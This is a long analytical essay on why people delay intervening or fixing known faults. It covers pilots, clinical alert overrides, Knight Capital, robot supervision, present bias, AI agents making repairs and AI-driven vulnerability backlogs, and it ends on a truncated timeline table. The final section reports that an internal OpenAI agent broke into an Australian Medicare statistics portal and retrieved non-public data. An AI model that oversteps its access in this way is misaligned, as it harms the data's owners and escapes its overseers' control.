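By far the largest difference between pilots who went around and those who landed from an unstable approach is in how risky the situation seemed to them. Those who landed mostly seem to have thought that the landing would be fine. Fear of punishment doesn't explain much, since hardly anyone expected a reprimand for going around, and nearly half said their company reprimands pilots for landing from an unstable approach. Pilots also can't be discounting a loss that falls on other people, because they would be in the crash too.

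However, the random choice determined only which event each pilot described, not whether they went around. Some of the abandoned approaches really were worse. Wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, affected 20% of abandoned approaches and 13% of those that ended in a landing. Contaminated runways affected 12% and 6%, respectively. Memory probably widened the gap too, because pilots who landed safely have since learned that the problem was manageable, while those who went around have a reason to remember it as dangerous.

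Colleagues may matter more than managers. Among pilots who went around, 56% recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed. Worse approaches would also produce more prompting, so persuasion doesn't explain the whole difference. But many standard callouts are conditional, so a pilot speaks only on seeing something wrong. If the other pilot says nothing, the approach may be fine, or they may have missed the problem or be afraid to mention it. Each pilot can take the other's silence as agreement. Responsibility can be shared in this way even if neither pilot is lazy or timid, which fits the nearly identical scores for willingness to challenge the crew.

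The pilots who landed were not necessarily wrong. Going around has its own dangers, and crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Blajev and Curtis accept that crews should go around only when landing is riskier, and that the Foundation's existing guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. Pilots who were asked for their own limits said that an aircraft should be on its flight path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed and rate of descent until about 500 feet. The Foundation's guidance for flying in cloud is that all of these should be right by 1,000 feet.

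However, some airlines' monitoring programs count an approach as unstable only when it breaks more than one limit, so their figures leave out the mildest cases. Pilots who landed also tended to agree afterwards that they should not have made that decision (4.15 out of 6, against 1.43 for those who went around), even though most described the landing as normal. A couple of airlines told the project that their crews obey the rule nearly every time. If that is right, the usual 3% depends a lot on how airlines treat the rule and can't be explained by something fixed in pilots.

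These tests measure whether people will abandon a plan more than whether they will override a machine. Fewer than a third of the crews who landed had been using automation alone when they recognised the problem. In hospitals, the machine issues the warning against the plan.

### Alerts that are usually wrong

When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software may warn of a high dose, an allergy, or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

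A high override rate may sound like negligence, but pharmacists and doctors who examined the records judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The type of alert makes a large difference. In the individual results that Poly and colleagues list, reviewers approved at least 83% of overridden allergy alerts in every study that reported them separately, but anything from none to 84% of overridden warnings about drug interactions. (The ranges in the review's own summary are wider, apparently because a few override rates got in among the appropriateness rates.)

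False alarms are a large part of the explanation. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure for all alerts is probably higher. A doctor who knew nothing except that 7.3% of these alerts matter should heed one only if missing a real problem is nearly 13 times as harmful as acting on a false alarm. That is certainly true of a fatal interaction but may not be true of a duplicate prescription. Doctors also know the patient, so they should be able to do better by judging each alert separately.

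People who notice a problem don't always manage to step in. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reported the lowest rate of appropriate overrides among the studies.

 

That study's reviewers judged only 85 of 289 overrides of alerts about drugs that could be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys to be appropriate. Doctors who had triggered more than 20 of these alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70% on average. The heaviest overriders' decisions were, if anything, slightly less often appropriate than their colleagues', so greater expertise with kidney patients doesn't seem to explain their higher override rate. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit after enough false alarms, causing clinicians to miss the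 alerts that matter.

Removing trivial alerts doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals had already reduced the number of unimportant drug interaction alerts. Doctors still overrode 60% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 68% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. If that sample was representative, doctors wrongly dismissed about 19% of all alerts. The true share may be lower, because the sample came from the 62 doctors and other prescribers who overrode most often. Some of the mistakes put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. Poly and colleagues report that in intensive care, adverse drug events followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones.

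The interruption takes up the doctor's time, while a missed warning mostly harms the patient, so one would also expect doctors here to set their threshold for stepping in too high. None of these studies can separate that effect from the effect of false alarms. Override records also don't show whether the doctor read the alert, so they combine doctors who considered a warning and rejected it with doctors who never took it in.

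Some doctors who override an alert still intend to act on it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020, and that their most common reason was "will monitor as recommended". That may be excellent medicine if someone does the monitoring. A separate problem is that people put off repairs that remain possible long after the decision.

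### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its automated system for sending orders to the stock market malfunctioned. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, investigated. According to its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The old code on that server did not track which orders the market had already filled, so it kept sending more.

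Before trading opened at 9:30 that morning, Knight's computers sent a group of staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, so they missed the warnings rather than ignoring them. Each recipient might have left the emails to the others, but we don't need to assume this if hardly anyone read such messages.

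After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large volume of shares building up in one of the firm's accounts but did not intervene. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected shares from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these were coming from. Within 45 minutes, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

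The technology team tried to find and fix the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which caused the old code to run on those servers too.

People need to know what is wrong with a system to repair it, but they can stop it knowing only that something is probably wrong. Knight's staff seem to have waited for a diagnosis, at an average cost of about $10 million a minute (a rough figure, since the final loss depended on what happened to the shares afterwards). Disconnecting the system would have had a cost too, but it handled only about 1% of trading in US shares, compared with 10% for Knight as a whole, so most of the firm's business might have carried on.

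It is unknown whether anyone at Knight considered disconnecting the system and held back for fear of blame. The SEC found that Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so anyone who did so would have had to justify the decision alone. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on an engineering blog, warns against using the SEC's order as a post-mortem of the accident. That seems right, because the order was written to establish that Knight had broken a rule. It sets out which controls the firm lacked and contains very little about how the situation looked to the people in the room. The 97 important emails are also much easier to pick out once one knows what they meant.

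### Sticking with the plan

The technology team kept trying to repair a running system, and pilots kept trying to land. Perhaps people become committed to what they are already doing. Or perhaps they would rather allow harm than risk causing it, and so prefer not to act.

Aviation researchers call the first of these "press-on-itis". An earlier Flight Safety Foundation analysis found it in 42% of 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing. The figure alone doesn't show that pressing on causes accidents, because crews also press on in the great majority of unstable approaches that end safely. Showing that would require comparing how often crews press on in approaches that end safely and in those that don't.

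The pilot survey is more informative. Pilots who landed anyway had been less able to anticipate a go-around than those who went around (3.29 against 4.11 out of 6), and reported slightly more reluctance to do the work it involves. They had prepared to land and had only seconds to switch to a manoeuvre they rarely perform. Blajev and Curtis suggest that the cockpit routine may contribute. At the height where the crew checks whether the approach is stable, the pilot flying often responds by announcing what will happen next, such as "Landing", which makes it harder to reconsider the landing lower down.

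A general preference for inaction explains these cases less well. Landing an aircraft is an action, and a doctor who cancels a prescription because of an alert does less than one who goes ahead with it. The pilots and doctors both finished what they had started. When supervising is the whole job and stepping in is easy, people can be too quick to intervene.

### When it is better to wait

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. In each tunnel, the robot eventually got stuck or went the wrong way. Participants could step in once per tunnel by marking a point on the map for the robot to head to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot covered.

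The 11 novices stepped in earliest, often as soon as the robot stopped moving. The 11 people with some experience (the intermediate group) and the five experts waited longer to see whether it would recover without help. On average, the robot covered more ground after the experts and the intermediate group helped than it did by itself. Help from novices made no clear difference overall, and sometimes made things worse. The novices were still about as confident as the experts (7.0 and 6.8 out of 10), while the intermediate group averaged only 4.2. Only 19 people gave ratings.

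The experts waited longer and got better results, but they also gave better directions. They pointed the robot away from the obstacle, while in one tunnel the others sent it into a narrow passage. An expert who stepped in early might have done just as well. People could also intervene only once per tunnel, which gave them a reason to wait that most overseers don't have. The differences are less certain than the published statistics imply, because there were only five experts and the analysis seems to treat the 108 runs as independent, although the same 27 people produced them.

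The results from one tunnel do directly support leaving the robot alone. The robot did well there until it made its only serious mistake near the end. It covered more ground without help than with it, and only a few participants spotted and corrected the mistake.

Waiting makes sense when the machine may recover and the delay is cheap. If waiting a little longer costs *d*, and stepping in costs *F*, the overseer should wait when:

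chance of recovery in that time > *d* ÷ *F*

If waiting ten more seconds loses ten seconds of exploration and stepping in takes a minute, waiting is worthwhile when the robot has a better than one in six chance of freeing itself in that time. One participant in the intermediate group similarly gave the robot 10 to 20 seconds because it sometimes solved the problem in that time.

By the same reasoning, Knight's staff should have disconnected the system at once, because every minute cost millions and it could not recover by itself. Both situations can arise in a single session with an AI agent. If the agent has failed a test and is trying another approach, the user loses little by letting it try, much as with the robot in the tunnel. But the user can't safely wait even a few seconds to see whether an agent that is about to delete a database changes course.

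Most of Jiang and colleagues' participants, especially the novices, would have preferred the robot to ask for help, and none said they would refuse. People would then not have to decide for themselves when to step in, at least when the robot can detect that it is in trouble. In the tunnel where the robot did best alone, its one serious mistake was to turn back along a passage it had already explored. It wasn't stuck, so it might well not have asked for help.

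## Why do people put off fixes they could make themselves?

Stopping a runaway system is urgent, but many known faults can wait. Suppose an AI agent has written a script that prepares a daily report, and the script always puts two columns in the wrong order. The user spends five minutes every morning swapping them back. They know that fixing the script would take half an hour and that they would recover that time in six mornings. They have the skill and authority to fix it, but six months later they are still swapping the columns by hand.

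Economists usually attribute this kind of delay to present bias, the tendency to give immediate costs and benefits extra weight over all later ones.

### Always tomorrow

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, practically everyone would choose the seven hours. On 1 April, most people would tend to put the work off, even though it will then take an hour longer. Ordinary impatience can't explain the switch, because a consistently impatient person would make the same choice on both dates.

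In their model, a cost felt today counts in full, and the person multiplies every later cost by a number between 0 and 1, which measures the bias. At 1 there is no bias. At 0.7, a half-hour job feels like 30 minutes if the person does it today and like 21 if they do it on any later day. For the script, each day's delay also adds five minutes of swapping columns:

| When the user makes the fix | Real cost in minutes | How it feels today |
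|---|---|---|
| Today | 30 | 30 |
| Tomorrow | 35 | 24.5 |
| In two days | 40 | 28 |
| In three days | 45 | 31.5 |

Someone without the bias would fix the script today, since waiting only adds to the time lost. To the biased user, waiting until tomorrow seems to save 5.5 minutes, so they wait. The next morning the fix feels like 30 minutes again, and waiting another day again looks better. A person who always expects to act tomorrow therefore never acts. With these figures, putting the fix off for a day feels better whenever the daily loss is below about 12.9 minutes, so a user could lose 12 minutes every day indefinitely to avoid a single 30-minute fix.

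O'Donoghue and Rabin call people who don't foresee their own future delay "naifs", and people who foresee it fully "sophisticates". Sophisticates have the same bias as naifs but know they will be tempted again tomorrow. They would accept a delay of one or two days, but would rather do the job now than wait three days. So they may put it off for up to two days, but if they can see that skipping today would mean waiting three days or more, they do it today.

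Most people probably foresee some of their tendency to put off work, but not all of it. In Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, people recruited online chose how many typing tasks to do on each of three days. They took on 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, but they predicted a gap of 10%. Cerrone and colleagues estimated the average bias at 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means no bias, and people's own forecast of it at 0.80 to 0.88.

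Foreseeing most of the bias may not be enough to prevent endless delay. Suppose the user's bias is 0.7 but they believe it will be 0.8 from tomorrow. They expect their future self to tolerate only one day's delay, so they think the script will be fixed within two days if they skip today. Two days is just tolerable, so they skip today, and tomorrow they reason the same way. To get the script fixed, this user would have to forecast a bias below 0.75. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) prove more generally in *Choice and Procrastination* that even slight overoptimism can cause endless delay in some situations. They also point out that the delay is endless only because the model is simple. Real people run into deadlines or eventually notice that their plans keep failing.

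A deadline limits the delay but can make the resulting loss large. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone must give up one of four Saturday films to write a report. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and the bias is 0.5. The naif compares losing 3 now with losing 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, and goes to the cinema. They put off the report again in each of the next two weeks, so they miss the best film. The sophisticate writes the report in the second week because they foresee that they would otherwise miss the last film.

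Even a small bias toward the present can make people put off a worthwhile fix. Someone who gives future effort 95% of the weight of effort today, and wrongly expects to do the fix tomorrow, would still put off 30 minutes of work on a problem that wastes a minute and a half a day, or about nine hours a year.

### How well the model fits

Tax refunds are a good test because people who are owed money have good reason to file early. Martinez, Meier and Sprenger (2017), in *Procrastination in the Field*, studied 22,526 filings at free tax-help centres in Boston. The filers earned about $17,000 a year on average and were due refunds of about $1,400. About 80% more people filed in the last week before the deadline than one would expect if they were impatient but consistent over time, even after allowing for some days being less convenient than others.

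A rush before a deadline could have causes other than present bias, so people's response to a larger payment is better evidence. Martinez and colleagues could fit the filing dates without present bias only by assuming impatience so extreme that a larger payment should have made no difference. But when the US government sent out stimulus payments in 2008, recipients filed about two days earlier, roughly as the present-bias model predicted. Even so, people filed 44 days before the deadline on average, and Martinez and colleagues class only 21% of them as potential procrastinators.

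Present bias also seems to depend on the kind of task. Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, paid students to complete tasks by a deadline and estimated that about 30% of them were likely to be present-biased. The bias was strong for a single task and absent for several similar ones, perhaps because people make room in their week for a regular chore. The estimate for single tasks roughly halved when the researchers counted attempts instead of completions, because some students had been too confident of finishing and had tried but failed. A one-off repair to a script is more like the single task, while a weekly session for clearing known faults is more like the repeated ones.

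In the same experiment, students who set themselves binding deadlines completed no more tasks than others. For years, the best-known evidence that such deadlines help came from a 2002 study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. The journal *Psychological Science* retracted the study in September 2026 after analysts found signs of data tampering, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Hyndman and Bisin had already repeated one of the study's two experiments in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2026) and found that deadlines had a negligible effect.

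The strongest evidence against the model comes from *Task completion without commitment* (Freeman and Laughren, 2024), in which people chose between doing a batch of chores today and waiting. When there were two possible dates, people chose to do the work at once 78% of the time, and they did so 52% of the time even when waiting would have meant fewer chores. The model would need a bias towards the future to fit these choices.

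This is hard to reconcile with Cerrone and colleagues' result, and Freeman and Laughren show that several other standard theories can't explain both kinds of finding either. It might matter that their participants had to log in every day anyway and received reminders, whereas someone who notices a faulty script is usually in the middle of something else. Many people may like getting a chore out of the way but dislike interrupting other work to start one.

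Some evidence comes from programmers, who use "technical debt" to mean the extra work that shortcuts in their code cause later. In *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt*, Becker (2019) gave software practitioners a questionnaire about trade-offs between work now and work later. Most gave less weight to outcomes further in the future, though how much less varied widely. A replication, *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering* (2019), found the same tendency among practitioners and students. Present bias could explain this, but so could consistent impatience, and questionnaire answers don't show what people do about a real defect.

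### Workarounds in hospitals

The user who swaps the columns every morning is at least dealing with the problem, which may be part of why it persists. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003), researchers watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and saw 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors and 166 were problems that got in the way of the work, such as missing medicines, broken equipment or a standard meal delivered to a diabetic patient.

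For 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what they needed to do to carry on caring for the patient. One nurse ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit. This solved her problem but left the other unit short, and she told nobody that the supply was unreliable. Nurses did something about the cause in only 7% of cases, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted simply telling somebody who might be able to help.

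Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift coping with failures. Tucker and Edmondson estimated that this costs a 200-bed hospital $256,000 a year in nursing time. They mostly chose hospitals known for excellent nursing, so an ordinary hospital may well do worse.

A nurse with a patient waiting has to use the workaround, which takes time that could have gone into finding the cause. Laziness is not a plausible explanation, since nine out of ten nurses whom the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average. Most of the nurses interviewed also found it satisfying to get round an obstacle. Speaking up could make them look incompetent, and 70% thought their manager expected them to manage alone.

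Many of these problems also began in other departments, so the nurses could report them but not repair them. Suppose a report takes 15 minutes and has a one in ten chance of getting the problem fixed. On average, each repair takes 150 minutes of reporting. A nurse who loses five minutes a week to the problem needs 30 weeks to get that time back, while a ward of 20 such nurses gets it back in a week and a half. A nurse who counts only their own time has little reason to report the problem, even without present bias. Past experience may make the odds look worse. One nurse said of suggestions for change, "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying."

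The study can't separate present bias from time pressure or discouragement, and all three probably contribute. It does show that skilled, conscientious people can work around the same kind of failure day after day, and that the better they are at this, the less others hear about it.

People can also leave a problem unfixed because they are planning a better fix. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin show that giving someone an attractive extra option can cause them to do nothing. Suppose the user could spend five minutes on a patch that cuts the daily loss from five minutes to one. With a bias of 0.7, patching today feels like losing 5 minutes and patching tomorrow feels like losing 6.3, so the user patches today.

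Now suppose the user also thinks of the full 30-minute fix. The patch would still leave 100 minutes of swapping columns over the next 100 days, so patching today feels like 75 minutes in all. Doing the full fix tomorrow feels like 24.5 minutes, so they drop the patch, plan the full fix, and never make it. The model assumes that people choose only one option. In practice the user could patch now and do the full fix later, but after the patch the full fix would save only a minute a day, so they would probably never get to it.

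### When it pays to wait

Some delay is sensible. If the user will be editing the script on Friday anyway, and the fix will then take 15 minutes instead of 30, waiting two days loses ten minutes to the fault but saves 15 on the fix. If the company will retire the script in five days, the fault will waste only 25 more minutes, so a 30-minute fix isn't worthwhile.

A newer reason for waiting is that AI may soon make the repair easier. Ethan Mollick discussed this in 2024 in *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, on his blog One Useful Thing. The name comes from an old puzzle about space travel. A ship that leaves today for Barnard's Star, six light years away, would take 12,000 years, but a later ship with a fusion engine might take under 50, so the first crew would do better to wait for it. Mollick had spent years building games to teach business skills, and thought he could have waited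 on at least two major projects if he had known how good AI would get.

For a known fault, the problem goes on doing damage while the person waits. Waiting another month is worthwhile only if:

fall in the cost of the fix over the month > damage done by the problem in that month

Suppose a fix takes ten hours now, but better AI will cut that time by 5% in a month. Waiting saves half an hour on the fix, so it is worthwhile only if the problem wastes less than half an hour that month. The faulty script wastes five minutes a day, or two and a half hours a month. If fixing it takes ten hours now, waiting a month saves time only if better AI cuts that by more than 25%.

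Even when waiting saves time, it may not save much. If the time needed for a fix falls by 5% a month, it nearly halves in a year, but the monthly saving shrinks as the fix gets quicker. Suppose a fix would take ten hours now and the problem wastes 0.3 hours a month. The best time to act is after about ten months, when the fix takes six hours. The problem has wasted three hours by then, so waiting has saved one hour in total. The damage should also include the risk of future problems. A security hole with a 1% chance each month of causing 100 hours of work adds an average of one hour of work a month, which is too much to justify waiting.

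Mollick warns that waiting can keep people from learning, gives them an excuse to put off anything, and depends on a forecast that may be wrong. A reader of his post raised a possibly better objection, that people who have started a project can switch to a better model when one comes out, while the crew of the slow spaceship can't change engines on the way. They will also have learned what the problem is, which they need to know to judge the AI's work.

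The calculation about waiting can also give people an excuse for present bias. With a bias of 0.7, a person will put off the ten-hour fix for a month as long as the problem wastes less than about 4.8 hours in that time, almost ten times the correct limit. If AI weren't improving at all, the person's limit would be 4.3 hours. So this person might sincerely say that they are waiting for a better model, when they would have put off nearly all of the same repairs anyway.

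Some people say they now make this calculation before starting almost any project. So far there is only anecdotal evidence about how many repairs they postpone as a result and whether they come back to them.

### The cost of an option nobody uses

The working paper *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) shows how having an AI that could do a job can make people worse off when ignoring it takes self-control. Ordinarily, having the AI couldn't hurt them, because they could always ignore it.

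Their model concerns a junior researcher who chooses between a short project that pays off now and a long one that pays more later. AI makes either project more likely to succeed, but the researcher gains skill only by working without it. The researcher also pays a price for resisting temptation:

price = strength of the self-control problem × (best payoff available now − payoff now from the chosen action)²

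AI raises the best payoff available now, so passing up that payoff takes more self-control, even for a researcher who doesn't use AI. In an invented example, the short project is worth 1 if it succeeds and the long one is worth 2. The chance of success is 40% without AI and 80% with it, and the strength of the self-control problem is 1.

| Working alone | AI not available | AI available |
|---|---|---|
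| Long project | 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64 | 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16 |
| Short project | 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24 |

Without AI, the researcher chooses the long project. When AI is available, a researcher who is patient enough still refuses to use it, in order to build skill, but now does better with the short project. Fudenberg and Levine call this "reversal". The availability of AI has changed what the researcher works on and made them worse off, even though they never use it.

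Some less patient researchers hand the long project to AI and learn nothing from it ("blowing off"), while others drop it for a short project that AI does ("discouragement"). AI can also lead people to gain skill when they otherwise wouldn't ("encouragement"), but only because it makes staying unskilled more uncomfortable.

In the patch example, the extra option harmed someone who misjudged what they would do the next day. The researcher in Fudenberg and Levine's model foresees everything correctly and is still worse off, because resisting temptation is unpleasant. This is theory without data, and the researcher's change of projects depends on the assumption that this unpleasantness rises with the square of the temptation. If it rose only in proportion to the temptation, the researcher would still be worse off but would not change projects.

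Someone who knows a script is faulty might have a choice between a long project, working out why it goes wrong, and a short one, clearing a few easy requests. If an agent is one click away, spending half an hour on the script probably feels harder than it used to. The user may then neither investigate the fault nor ask the agent to.

### When an agent makes the repair

Most users presumably will ask the agent, and the present-bias model suggests that this should help, because people delay repairs to put off their own effort. Suppose a fault wastes five minutes a day, and describing it to the agent and checking the result takes ten. Acting today then feels like 10 minutes and acting tomorrow like 10.5, so the user acts today. At that daily loss, users will act on any repair that takes less than about 11.7 minutes of their own time. Many small faults that people have tolerated for years should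 take less than that.

People can also use an agent to commit themselves to a fix. Someone who resolves to fix the script tomorrow will face the same temptation to put it off then, but if they tell an agent today to start on it tomorrow, the work will begin whether or not they feel like it.

The user still has to check the agent's repair, though. Suppose a proper review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing today feels like 15 minutes of work and reviewing tomorrow feels like 14, even counting the five minutes a day that the old script wastes until somebody approves the new version. So the user puts off the review just as they put off the repair, and the finished fix goes unused.

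They could also accept the fix without reviewing it. That ends the daily nuisance at once, but it may introduce a defect that goes unnoticed and causes trouble later, perhaps for somebody else. A present-biased person would find this the most attractive choice, which may be why one of the AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed called accepting unchecked work a "discipline problem".

Agents also make workarounds easier. If an agent swaps the columns every morning, the user loses only a few seconds and has almost no reason to fix the script. Leaving it unfixed may be the right decision for the user, but colleagues who run the same script still get the wrong columns. Like the nurse who borrowed linen, the user tells nobody about the fault.

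There is little direct evidence on which of these effects is largest. The tax filers, students and nurses had no agents, and the logs and surveys of people who do have them record approvals, interruptions and reviews, not how long a known fault stays in place. Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment in which they give people working software with a few known faults that they can fix, let a randomly chosen half use an agent, and check after a month which faults remain. The researchers would need to test each repair themselves, because if they only counted faults marked as fixed, people who accepted every repair without reading it would appear to do best.

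## Are problems now found faster than they are fixed?

A team can fall behind on repairs even when everyone works hard, because faults may arrive faster than people can fix them. This is different from putting off a repair there is time to make, as when someone swaps two columns every morning instead of fixing the script.

Two measures show whether a team is falling behind. Repair time is the time between finding a problem and fixing it. The backlog is the number of known problems that remain unfixed.

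Suppose a team finds 25 problems a week and fixes all of them. It then installs a scanner that finds 40 a week. The team still fixes 25, so the backlog grows by 15 a week and reaches 780 after a year. If the team fixes problems in the order they were found, a problem found then waits about 31 weeks (780 ÷ 25).

Average repair time can stay low while the backlog grows. If the team always fixes the 25 easiest new problems and never gets to the other 15, the backlog reaches 780, but the average repair time stays under a week because it covers only problems the team has fixed.

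Finding more problems can reduce the number that get fixed. Suppose a team has 100 hours a week, and each report takes one hour to check and three to fix. It can check and fix 25 reports a week. If 40 arrive, checking them all takes 40 hours, which leaves time for only 20 fixes.

### Flaws in open-source software

Since April 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners have used its Claude models to look for security flaws in important software through Project Glasswing. Much of this software is open source, meaning anyone can read the code, and the maintainers who look after it are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws it reports to maintainers and the ones they patch. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the same counts in May.

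| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The backlog tripled. The share patched doubled, but that doesn't show maintainers got faster, since they had had many of the reports for longer. At 23 a week, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent nothing more. However, the reports are spread over 680 projects, which average six or seven unpatched flaws each, so some projects may be up to date while others are far behind.

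In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the usual 90 days that maintainers get before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic was probably missing some fixes that maintainers didn't announce. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first reason no longer explains much. By 2 November, the 1,596 reports from May were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had addressed those reports, 967 would still have had no known patch.

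Some of those 967 may not be real flaws. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the reports made by May, and 3,225 of those made by November, without an independent check. Even if half of these were false alarms, the backlog would have tripled, from about 930 to about 2,850. Anthropic said in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably covers only patched bugs, so it is compatible with a large and growing backlog.

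Outsiders can't easily check these numbers because Anthropic withholds the details of most flaws until the disclosure period ends. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in June that there was "something fishy about the data" (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

The security company VulnCheck is more pessimistic. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 11,813 new findings between 8 September and 2 November, but only 15 new fixes. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of its 37,966 findings to maintainers, who can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. VulnCheck also took its total of 217 fixes from Anthropic's detailed ledger, which lags well behind the 629 patches on the main dashboard. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, likewise finds that only part of the criticism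 is justified, and notes that the count leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly patch in their own products.

Anthropic also has its own backlog of unreported findings, and it says that human review is the slowest step. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of those. Meanwhile, other people are finding the same flaws. VulnCheck's count of duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in eight weeks, although some of the increase may reflect how Anthropic updates the ledger.

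Anthropic's OSS Scanner avoids the wait by sending findings straight to maintainers who ask for them, so the maintainers do the checking. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed the other nine.

This evidence comes from one company's reports and covers less than a year. It shows a widening gap in one part of software security since May 2026, but not whether maintainers were already falling behind before AI began finding flaws in bulk.

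### Companies that fix their own code

Repairs seem to go much faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing one of Anthropic's models. Business customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a coordinated disclosure process. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic has also repaired its own systems on a large scale.

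These flaws may have been easier to fix or less serious than the open-source ones. Only Mozilla's total comes with the number of flaws found, so the other companies could have fixed thousands and still have a growing backlog.

### How fast was the PHP repair?

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws known together as PHP2Shell. Under certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The maintainers released the fixes earlier than planned because identifiers for the flaws had leaked, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).

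This repair took about two years measured from the first discovery of a flaw, though it looks fast measured from the first attacks. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the public release. Researchers had privately reported working attacks months earlier, and the PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, says it found one of the two flaws in 2024. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that work on that flaw stalled for months because the people involved could not agree on a fix.

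In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, Whittaker (2026) explains the delay more simply, saying that nobody fixed the bugs found in 2024 because they didn't seem exploitable. Both accounts could be true, since people have little reason to settle an argument about a flaw that seems harmless. Then researchers at the security company Calif worked out an exploit with some help from AI. Leaving a flaw unfixed may be sensible at first and become dangerous later, so old backlogs need fresh assessment as attackers' tools improve.

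The eventual response limited the damage. The plan was to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release, and Whittaker reports that the expected wave of mass break-ins did not follow at first. But a patch protects only servers whose owners install it, and many were running outdated versions. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched seven more critical flaws in November, including one left over from the incomplete October fix.

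PHP's security team has the same basic problem as the team with the new scanner. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors. One of them reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. Whittaker says that reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same.

### The Medicare breach

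Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) summarises documents that the government later gave to parliament, which show where the delays occurred.

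| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's security team documented the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
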